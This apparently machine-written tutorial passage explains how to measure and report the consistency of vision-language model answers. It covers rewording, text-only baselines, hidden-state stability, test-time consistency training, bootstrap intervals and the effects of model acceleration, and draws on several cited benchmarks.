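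In the other PadChest results, MedGemma answered 98% of questions correctly without the image but only 42% with it. Always answering "yes" would give only 81%, so the wording must reveal nearly all the answers. Adding the image changed 492 answers, 486 of them from right to wrong.

This makes the group names misleading. On PadChest, "Ideal" answers were right only 6.2% of the time for MedGemma and never for the trained LLaVA-Rad. In one example, the targeted version of MedGemma answered a question about infiltrates correctly ("yes") without the image and incorrectly ("no") with it.

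The MIMIC-CXR set is a better test of the claim about training. On this set, the total share of unchanged answers was 55% for MedGemma, 65% after targeted training and 81% after full training. A perfect reader whose text-only answers were always "yes" would score 50%. The original model was close to that level, and the fully trained one was well above it.

The expected match may be higher than 50%, because a model can guess some answers from the question alone, even in a balanced set. The fully trained MedGemma was 84.3% accurate on the larger set of MIMIC-CXR questions in PSF-Med. If it was equally accurate on these 98 questions, its text-only accuracy was at least 65%, since removing the image changed only 19% of its answers. The observed match of 81% is above this minimum, but the comparison is inconclusive without the actual text-only accuracy.

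The rise in the "Dangerous" share also overstates how much more often the answers matched the text-only ones. That group grew by 52 questions, from 25 to 77, but the number of answers that matched the text-only ones rose by only 25, from 54 to 79. The other 27 questions moved from the "Worst" group, where the answers already matched the text-only ones, because their answers stopped flipping when the question was reworded.

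#### Does stability come at the cost of using the image?

Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between flip rate and "Dangerous" share was −0.89. This is partly because of the definitions, since only consistent answers can be "Dangerous". Calculating "Dangerous" answers as a share of consistent answers removes that link, and the correlation with flip rate is still −0.83. But much of the correlation comes from two extreme results on PadChest, from the original MedGemma and LLaVA-Rad. Without them, it is about −0.49.

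PSF-Med's evidence is also mixed on whether models that answer reworded questions more consistently rely less on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a plain grey image on 2,499 MIMIC-CXR questions and checked how many answers stayed the same. MedGemma-27B had the lowest flip rate under rewording (9.4%) and kept the most answers without the X-ray (85.0%), while MedGemma-4B had a flip rate of 18.2% and kept 66.4%. But CheXagent had the highest flip rate (28.1%) and still kept 71.2% of its answers, more than MedGemma-4B did.

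They also measured the share of a model's attention that fell on the region a radiologist had marked as abnormal. In a sample of 200 PadChest questions, this share was 8.4% when rewording changed the answer and 14.2% when it didn't. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a model relies on, but this result suggests that a model can make good use of the image and also give stable answers.

#### The upper bound and other checks

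Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that their measure gives an upper bound on reliance on text, because a model may use the image to adjust its confidence without changing its answer. They also tested replacing each image with five random ones. Between 78% and 97% of "Dangerous" answers stayed the same after the swaps, compared with 26% to 77% of "Ideal" ones. With a black image, 97% to 100% of "Dangerous" answers stayed the same. The black-image test shows that the result doesn't depend much on how the testers remove the image, but it can't distinguish a model that ignores the image from one that reads it and reaches the same answer.

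One proposal is to train models with a reward for consistency only when their answer differs from the one they give without the image. This could penalise correct answers, because the text-only answer is often right. Training on pairs of images with opposite right answers to the same question would avoid the problem.

### Changes inside the model behind an unchanged answer

A model's answer can also stay the same while the numbers it computes internally change. At each layer, a VLM represents its input as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers with access to these numbers can measure how much they differ when the input changes.

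Wani and colleagues did this for changes to the image, using multiple-choice questions from SEED-Bench and a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B. They defined drift as the cosine distance between the final-layer representations for the original and the changed image, and divided it by the average distance between unrelated images to give it a scale.

| Change to the image | Trials with a changed answer | Images with at least one changed answer | Drift, as a share of the distance between unrelated images |
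|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting | 6.2% | 16.8% | 4.1% |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% | 16.9% | 4.6% |
| Scaling | 7.9% | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Added text | 19.2% | 23.9% | 77.7% |

Across all types of change, 37.6% of images had at least one changed answer. The added text, such as "Answer is X", named an option that the model hadn't chosen. It left about 81% of answers unchanged but moved the internal representation more than three quarters of the way to that of an unrelated image.

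The 77.7% drift is an average over all trials, including those where the answer changed. Even if drift averaged 200% in those trials, it would still average about 49% in the rest. More importantly, the figure comes from representations of freely generated answers, which also change when the model words its answer differently. Wani and colleagues say they rely more on measurements without this problem, which show smaller movements.

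Drift isn't necessarily a fault, because adding a sentence to an image changes its content, and a model that reads the image should represent it differently. A model that ignored the image would have no drift. Stable answers can also come from a poor model. The smallest version of LLaVA-OneVision had the fewest affected images of the eight models in the study (19.9%), but it was also the least accurate, scoring 33% when random guessing would score 25%.

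#### Measuring only changes that matter to the answer

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measure changes inside the models that are relevant to which answer they choose. Their benchmark, MMStableBench, has 19,452 facts about species and landmarks, each written as a four-option question. The variants reword or translate the question, reorder the options, or show the subject from nearer or further away.

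The margin retention score (MRS) starts from the lead of the model's original answer over each other option, measured in logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities). For each of three layers, a linear approximation estimates how much of this lead the change in the hidden state removes. If D is the largest proportional loss against any option, averaged over the layers, then

MRS = 1 / (1 + D).

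If the estimated lead shrinks from 4 to 3, D is 0.25 and MRS is 0.8. If the lead disappears, MRS is 0.5. These scores are the same whether or not the original answer is right.

The second score, latent knowledge support-structure stability (KSS), applies only to questions that the model first answers correctly. It divides the hidden state into blocks and estimates how much each block supports the right answer over its strongest rival. If s_b is the support from block b before the change and s′_b the support after it, then at each layer

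KSS = 2 Σ min(s_b, s′_b) / (Σ s_b + Σ s′_b).

Suppose two blocks contribute 3 and 1 before the change and 1 and 3 after it. Total support is the same, but KSS is 2 × (1 + 1)/8 = 0.5 because each block's contribution has changed.

Among the 15 models Shi and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B had almost equal accuracy (77.1% and 77.4%), but their average MRS values were 0.861 and 0.757. LLaVA-1.5-7B was especially sensitive to the order of the options, with an MRS of 0.412 for reordering and 0.832 for rewording.

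In one example, LLaVA-1.5-13B correctly placed a museum in Brisbane both when the question was reworded and when the photograph showed a closer view. MRS was at least 0.99 in both cases, but KSS was 0.97 for the rewording and 0.43 for the closer view. Among right answers in the top quarter by MRS, 12.4% were in the bottom quarter by KSS. That figure would be about 25% if the two scores were unrelated, so they overlap but don't measure the same thing.

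Low internal stability predicts later errors. Shi and colleagues compared inputs with high and low KSS on which the models were equally confident. As they applied random image changes one after another, the share of inputs that the models had answered correctly every time fell from 99.1% to 97.7% for high KSS and from 96.9% to 89.3% for low KSS. In a separate test, they calculated each item's scores from all but one type of variant and measured accuracy on the remaining type. DeepSeek-VL-7B was 18.0 points more accurate on the top quarter of items by MRS than on the bottom quarter, and 13.5 points more accurate when items were ranked by KSS.

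Neither score can replace the text-only baseline. If a model ignored images, a new photograph wouldn't change its hidden states, so both scores would be a perfect 1. The scores also need a control with a different right answer. Shi and colleagues included one by switching to inputs about a different fact, which changed both scores much more than variants of the same fact did.

### Making a model agree with itself at test time

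Some methods try to produce consistency directly. In *Test-Time Consistency*, Chou and colleagues adjust a model's weights separately for each test item, without using the reference answer:

1. The model answers several variants of the item.
2. A program groups similar answers and takes the most frequent answer in the largest group as the consensus.
3. A few training steps make the consensus more likely for every variant and bring the models' word probabilities for the variants closer together.
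4. The program keeps the step at which the answers agree most.

The table shows results on the reworded questions from MM-R3. In the main test, Chou and colleagues trained and scored the model on the same rewordings, so some of the increase in agreement comes from the test setup. In a stricter test, they trained on a separate set of rewordings.

| Model | Agreement: before | Same rewordings | Separate rewordings | Accuracy: before | Same rewordings | Separate rewordings |
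|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 65.8% | 93.6% | 81.1% | 66.7% | 72.1% | 71.9% |
| LLaVA-Next | 49.2% | 85.2% | 73.5% | 42.9% | 44.7% | 42.7% |
| InternVL3 | 46.9% | 76.9% | 64.9% | 43.5% | 44.3% | 46.1% |

Agreement rose by 15 to 24 points even with separate rewordings, so the method does more than memorise the test questions. Accuracy rose much less, and for LLaVA-Next it fell slightly.

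The gap was wider in a task where the model had to name an object hidden behind a mask. After training, Qwen2-VL's agreement rose from 34.6% to 99.5%, but its accuracy rose only from 29.1% to 30.4%, so it was still wrong about 70% of the time.

The consensus helps when most of the original answers are right. For a road sign, a model originally answered "13th street", "roundabout" and "roundabout", and training corrected "13th street". For four restyled pictures of a television studio, it originally answered living room twice, office once and "studio with camera, lights, and chairs" once. After training, it answered living room for all four, so training had removed the only answer that was nearly right.

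Model B's accuracy could fall or rise if it became perfectly consistent. If B gave each item's most frequent answer to every wording of that item, it would be right on all wordings of items 1 and 2. On items 3 to 5, its right and wrong answers are tied at two each, so its overall accuracy would be 40% if every tie went to the wrong answer and 100% if every tie went to the right one.

Chou and colleagues don't report any test with the image removed. Their training compares the model's answers only with each other, so it doesn't penalise consistent answers that the model could have given from the question alone. A tester could check for this by running the text-only baseline on each item before and after the training steps, and by adding pairs of images for which the same question has different right answers.

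## Comparing models and reporting the scores

To compare two models fairly, a tester gives both the same images, question variants and option orders, and applies the same rule for matching answers. The tester then compares the results item by item. A hard item lowers both models' scores, so its difficulty has little effect on the difference between them. The same procedure works for two versions of one model, such as those before and after an update.

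### How much a score depends on the choice of items

Every test uses a sample of items, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the whole test many times with new items, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. For a share p measured on N items, the interval extends roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

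on either side. A flip rate of 20% on 98 items has an interval of 8 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Halving the interval takes four times as many items.

Writing more variants of the same items is a poor substitute for adding new items, because answers to variants of one item are not independent. Suppose a test has 100 items with four wordings each, and two models follow the same patterns as A and B in the running example, so that both get 60% of the 400 answers right. If the tester treats each answer as a separate observation, the formula gives a margin of error of 4.8 points either way for both models. The correct calculation treats each item's average as one observation.

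| Model | Accuracy on a single item | Overall accuracy, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% or 0% | 60% ± 9.6 points |
| B | 75% or 50% | 60% ± 2.4 points |

Model A gets all four wordings of an item right or all four wrong, so three of its answers add no information. Model B scores close to 60% on every item, so its accuracy hardly depends on which items the test includes.

For scores without a simple formula, such as CS(k) or MRR, the tester can use the bootstrap, which resamples the test's own items:

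1. Draw as many items as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every variant of each drawn item, with both models' answers.
3. Compute each model's score and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

If several questions share an image, drawing images is safer than drawing questions. The interval accounts only for the choice of items, not for invalid rewordings or the choice of wordings.

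*TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 327 questions in 86 groups. Each question requires text, an image and a sound recording. Questions in a group share a scene but have different right answers, and a model passes the group only if it gets all of them right. Kang and colleagues resampled whole groups 10,000 times, because resampling single questions would have made the confidence intervals too narrow.

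They also state that differences of three points or more in group accuracy are statistically significant, even after correcting for many comparisons. This can't be right, because three points is fewer than three of the 86 groups. Even if one model passed three groups that the other failed, and failed none that the other passed, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided a quarter of the time. The published scores also have a problem, since the best model's group accuracy of 71.2% would be 61.2 groups. The resampling method is sound, but the scores are best read as approximate.

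### Comparing a model with its accelerated version

Developers often modify a finished model to make it cheaper to run. Quantization stores its weights with fewer bits, and token reduction discards some of the vectors that represent the image. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Acceleration Cause Hidden Instability in Vision Language Models?*, studied eight such methods on four open VLMs and ten benchmarks. They compared each accelerated model with its original, using two measures:

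- the divergence ratio (DR) is the share of questions to which the two give different answers, right or wrong;
- the negative divergence ratio (NDR) is the share that the original answers correctly and the accelerated model answers incorrectly.

In the notation used earlier for rewording (L right answers lost, G gained, and D changes from one wrong answer to another),

DR = (L + G + D)/N,

NDR = L/N,

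accuracy drop = (L − G)/N.

A reader who has all three figures can therefore work out G and D. The table gives averages over the ten benchmarks for LLaVA-1.5. (One benchmark, POPE, uses a different score in place of accuracy.)

| Acceleration method | Accuracy drop | DR | NDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8(), quantization | 0.01 | 4.71% | 1.21% |
| FastV, token reduction | 0.69 | 7.00% | 2.14% |
| PyramidDrop, token reduction | 0.54 | 9.91% | 2.87% |
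| SparseVLM, token reduction | 0.78 | 12.22% | 3.59% |
| VisionZip, token reduction | 0.76 | 13.80% | 4.07% |
| HiRED, token reduction | 0.56 | 18.23% | 5.29% |
| AWQ, quantization | 0.92 | 19.17% | 5.69% |
| GPTQ, quantization | 1.45 | 20.72% | 6.55% |

HiRED reduced accuracy less than FastV did, but it changed more than twice as many answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen HiRED as the safer method.

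On AI2D, a set of 3,088 multiple-choice questions about diagrams, VisionZip changed 17.7% of the answers but raised accuracy only from 55.25% to 55.73%, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. About 5.5% of the answers went from right to wrong, 6.0% from wrong to right and 6.1% from one wrong answer to another.

Pairing the answers by question narrows the interval for the difference between these two accuracies. If they came from two unrelated groups of 3,088 questions, the interval would extend about 2.5 points either way. Because both versions answered the same questions, only the 171 losses and roughly 186 gains create uncertainty, and the interval extends 1.2 points either way. The half-point rise is still well within that margin.

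Some of the highest DRs may come from phrasing, because two open-ended answers can differ in a word and mean the same thing. GPTQ changed 45.6% of LLaVA-1.5's answers on TextVQA, a set of open-ended questions about text in images, while accuracy rose by 2.1 points. In a medical test where more than 40% of the questions were open-ended, LLM.int8() changed 25.8% of LLaVA-Med's answers, compared with the 4.7% average for LLaVA-1.5. NDR is less affected by phrasing because it counts only answers that changed from right to wrong.

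#### What changing the text did to DR and NDR

Sun and colleagues also altered the questions in two benchmarks, GQA and VQAv2, and again compared each accelerated model with its original. Some of the 35 kinds of alteration, such as using synonyms or a more formal tone, keep the meaning. Others drop the nouns or shuffle the words, so the results cover damaged questions as well as reworded ones.

DR rose in 28 of the 32 combinations of model, method and benchmark, but NDR rose in only 16. For Qwen2.5-VL with AWQ on VQAv2, DR rose from 8.6% to 17.6% and NDR from 1.6% to 3.3%. For LLaVA-1.5 with VisionZip on GQA, DR rose from 14.5% to 14.6%, while NDR fell from 6.2% to 4.4%.

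NDR fell because the original model had fewer right answers for the accelerated model to lose. The altered text cut the original's accuracy on GQA from 62% to about 41%. The accelerated model lost about 10% of those right answers with the unaltered text and about 11% with the altered text, so the fall in NDR doesn't show that it became more reliable. NDR is easier to interpret next to the original model's accuracy on the same questions.

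For HiRED on GQA with LLaVA-1.5, Sun and colleagues report that altering the text raised DR from 13.3% to 47.1%. For the other four token-reduction methods, DR on the altered questions was between 9% and 15%. The accuracy figures suggest an error, because HiRED's accuracy is listed as 61.226% both with and without the altered text, while the other methods' accuracy fell to about 40%. Sun and colleagues most likely compared HiRED's answers to the unaltered questions with the original model's answers to the altered ones. The 47.1% would then mix the effect of acceleration with the effect of changing the text.

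The same thing seems to have happened with LLaVA-Next on VQAv2, where HiRED's accuracy is 77.571% for unaltered questions, altered images and altered text. Without these two text results, DR still rose in 26 of 30 combinations, so the general pattern holds.

### How instructions can reorder models

Rewording a question affects only one item, but changing an instruction that applies to every item, such as "answer with the option letter", can shift the scores on all of them in the same direction.

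*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 instructions on ten models, using two sets of multiple-choice questions about images and one about videos. Accuracy deviated by up to 15% for some models and instructions. Chance explains little of this, because repeated runs of the open models on one benchmark had a standard deviation below 0.3 points. The program that read the answers didn't cause much of it either, since it agreed with a human reader more than 99% of the time in a manual check of two models.

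One way to score a model is to use a baseline instruction that simply asks for the letter of the right option. Another is to take a trimmed mean over different instructions, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of the results. The two methods rank models differently on MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 college-level questions.

| Model | Baseline instruction | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 59.3% | 57.9% |
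| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.5% | 57.8% |

GPT-4o trails Gemini by 4.8 points on the baseline but leads by 0.8 on the trimmed mean. With this many questions, a 0.8-point gap is too small to rank the two models, so it is safer to conclude only that Gemini's clear lead disappears.

A single instruction can favour one kind of model. Ismithdeen and colleagues found that the open models generally did best with short, direct instructions, while the two closed models did better when the instruction left room for reasoning. The baseline therefore suited the open models. Letting each developer choose an instruction would instead favour developers who try more of them, since they are more likely to find one that scores well by chance. A tester can run every model on the same varied set of instructions and report the spread of scores, or choose each model's instruction using a separate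 set of questions.

Some of the instructions behind the 15% do more than reword the question, so the figure doesn't estimate the effect of ordinary rephrasing. A model that follows these instructions isn't being inconsistent. One tells the model to act as a careless student, which roughly halved the closed models' accuracy. Another suggests that option A has a 25% chance of being right.

#### Smaller effects in newer tests

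Kang and colleagues gave the models in TRIAD three paraphrases of the standard instruction. The gap between the best and worst paraphrase ranged from 1.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing the answer options lowered the models' scores far more, by 45 to 73 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 90.4% to 18.4%, while the score for people tested on a sample of 100 questions fell only from 95.1% to 88.4%.

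The two effects aren't directly comparable, because answering without options is a different task and needs different scoring. Two language models judged the open answers, and the 18.4% is the average of their verdicts. The judges agreed in accepting only 9.4% of Gemini's answers, so they must have disagreed on about 18%. But even if every answer that either judge accepted were right, accuracy would be only 27%.

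Many answers can change even when accuracy barely does. When Kang and colleagues asked models for step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct choice, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy moved by only 0.7 points, but 12% of its answers changed. Baichuan-Omni-1.5's accuracy moved by 0.5 points, and 31% of its answers changed.

Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested *RECAP*, a training method that encourages a VLM to look back at the image during long reasoning, on reworded questions from HallusionBench, a set designed to provoke errors about images. They had GPT-4 reword each question five times and told it to keep the answer the same while changing the wording as much as possible. The two papers share a first author, so they are not fully independent.

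For three VLMs, each trained or adjusted in four ways, average accuracy on the rewordings was 0.4 to 0.8 points below accuracy on the originals. The order of the four methods stayed the same for every VLM, with RECAP always first and GRPO, a standard training method, third. Rewording appears much less disruptive in these results than in Promptception.

Part of the difference comes from the design. GPT-4 reworded each question separately, so gains on some questions could cancel losses on others, as they do for model B. The paper gives no flip rate.

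The standard deviation of accuracy across the five rewordings was 0.84 to 0.97 points for RECAP and 2.47 to 3.70 for the other methods. The higher values are hard to explain because, with HallusionBench's roughly one thousand questions, unrelated changes to single answers would produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.6 points. Either some of the five sets of rewordings were consistently harder than others, or the figure measures something else. In either case, the spread for GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2.81 points) is larger than its gap to the next-best method (1.2 points), so a test with only one rewording might have ranked the two in the wrong order.

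People checked a fifth of the rewordings and rejected 8% of those as invalid. If the rest contained errors at the same rate and nobody replaced the faulty ones, about 6% of all the rewordings were faulty, and more than a quarter of the questions had at least one faulty rewording.

### Combining accuracy and consistency in one number

A single score makes it easy to rank models, but the ranking then depends on how the score weighs its parts. MM-R3, the benchmark by Chou and colleagues, has an overall score that combines an average for correctness, x, with an average for consistency, y. It uses the harmonic mean,

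2xy / (x + y),

which stays closer to the lower of the two values. A model with values of 90% and 10% would score 50% on an ordinary average but only 18% on the harmonic mean.

On reworded questions, the overall score puts GPT-4o (61.94) above GPT-4V (60.43), although GPT-4V was more accurate.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement across rewordings | Harmonic mean of these two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.99% | 60.87% | 53.0 |
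| GPT-4V | 50.22% | 55.26% | 52.6 |

The scores in the last column are lower than the published overall scores, so the two averages must also include more lenient measures. The models rank in the same order, but the gap between them is small. With an ordinary weighted average, GPT-4V would rank first if accuracy had a weight above about 63%. Users could reasonably choose different weights depending on whether they need correct answers or consistent ones.

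Randomness also affects the comparison, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Compared with each model's agreement on repeated identical questions, rewording lowered agreement by 21 points for GPT-4V and 25 for GPT-4o. GPT-4V still gets the lower consistency score because its answers agreed less often even when the question was identical.

A model that ignores the question can also get a higher harmonic mean of accuracy and consistency than a more accurate model. On balanced yes/no questions, a model that always answers "yes" is 50% accurate and 100% consistent, so its harmonic mean is 67. A model with 60% accuracy and 70% consistency gets only 65.

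PARC (2025), a framework for testing how VLMs respond to changed prompts, has a reliability score that combines accuracy with certainty. Such a score penalises a model for being confidently wrong, which matters because users may act on a confident answer without checking it. A simplified version, which is not PARC's own formula, shows how this works. Let a right answer earn points equal to the model's certainty, and let a wrong answer lose points in the same way. If models A and B are 90% certain of every answer, both score

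0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

If B's certainty drops to 60% when it is wrong, its score rises to 0.54 − 0.24 = 0.30. The increase is justified because B is less certain of its wrong answers, but its answers still contradict each other on every item. A score based on the certainty of each single answer therefore can't replace a flip rate or a consensus score, which measure consistency across several answers.

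### A reporting table for models A and B

It is safer to report the separate scores side by side, as in the table for the running example. The ranges in brackets are 95% bootstrap intervals from resampling the five items.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all wordings | 60% (20–100%) | 60% (50–70%) |
| Average change rate | 0% | 53% (40–67%) |
| Flip rate | 0% | 100% |
| Pairwise agreement | 100% | 40% (33–47%) |
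| CS(2) | 60% (20–100%) | 30% (17–43%) |
| CS(4) | 60% (20–100%) | 0% |
| MRR | 0.70 (0.40–1.00) | 0.80 (0.75–0.85) |
| Mean absolute change in reciprocal rank | 0 | 0.27 (0.20–0.33) |
| Text-only accuracy | 60%, with the same answers as with the image | not measured |

Some entries have no interval because every item has the same value, so resampling can't produce any variation. These entries are still uncertain. If a model's true flip rate were 45%, a test with five items would find no flips about 5% of the time. For a result of 0% or 100%, a tester should use this kind of probability to calculate a limit on the true rate, instead of using the bootstrap.

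The last row matters most for A, whose answers don't depend on the image. B needs the same test before anyone can say which is the better choice.

A reader also needs the following details to interpret the table or repeat the test:

- the number of variants per item and who or what wrote them (here, an original and three invented rewordings);
- the share of variants that kept the meaning, who checked them, and whether the checkers saw the image (here, all are valid by assumption);
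- the rule that decides whether two answers match, and whether partial credit counts as right;
- the temperature, and how often the model agrees with itself when the question is repeated word for word (here, always);
- the number of candidate answers and the method used to rank them (here, four candidates);
- the number of items, and whether the intervals come from resampling whole items;
- the text-only accuracy, and the share of answers that stay the same without the image.
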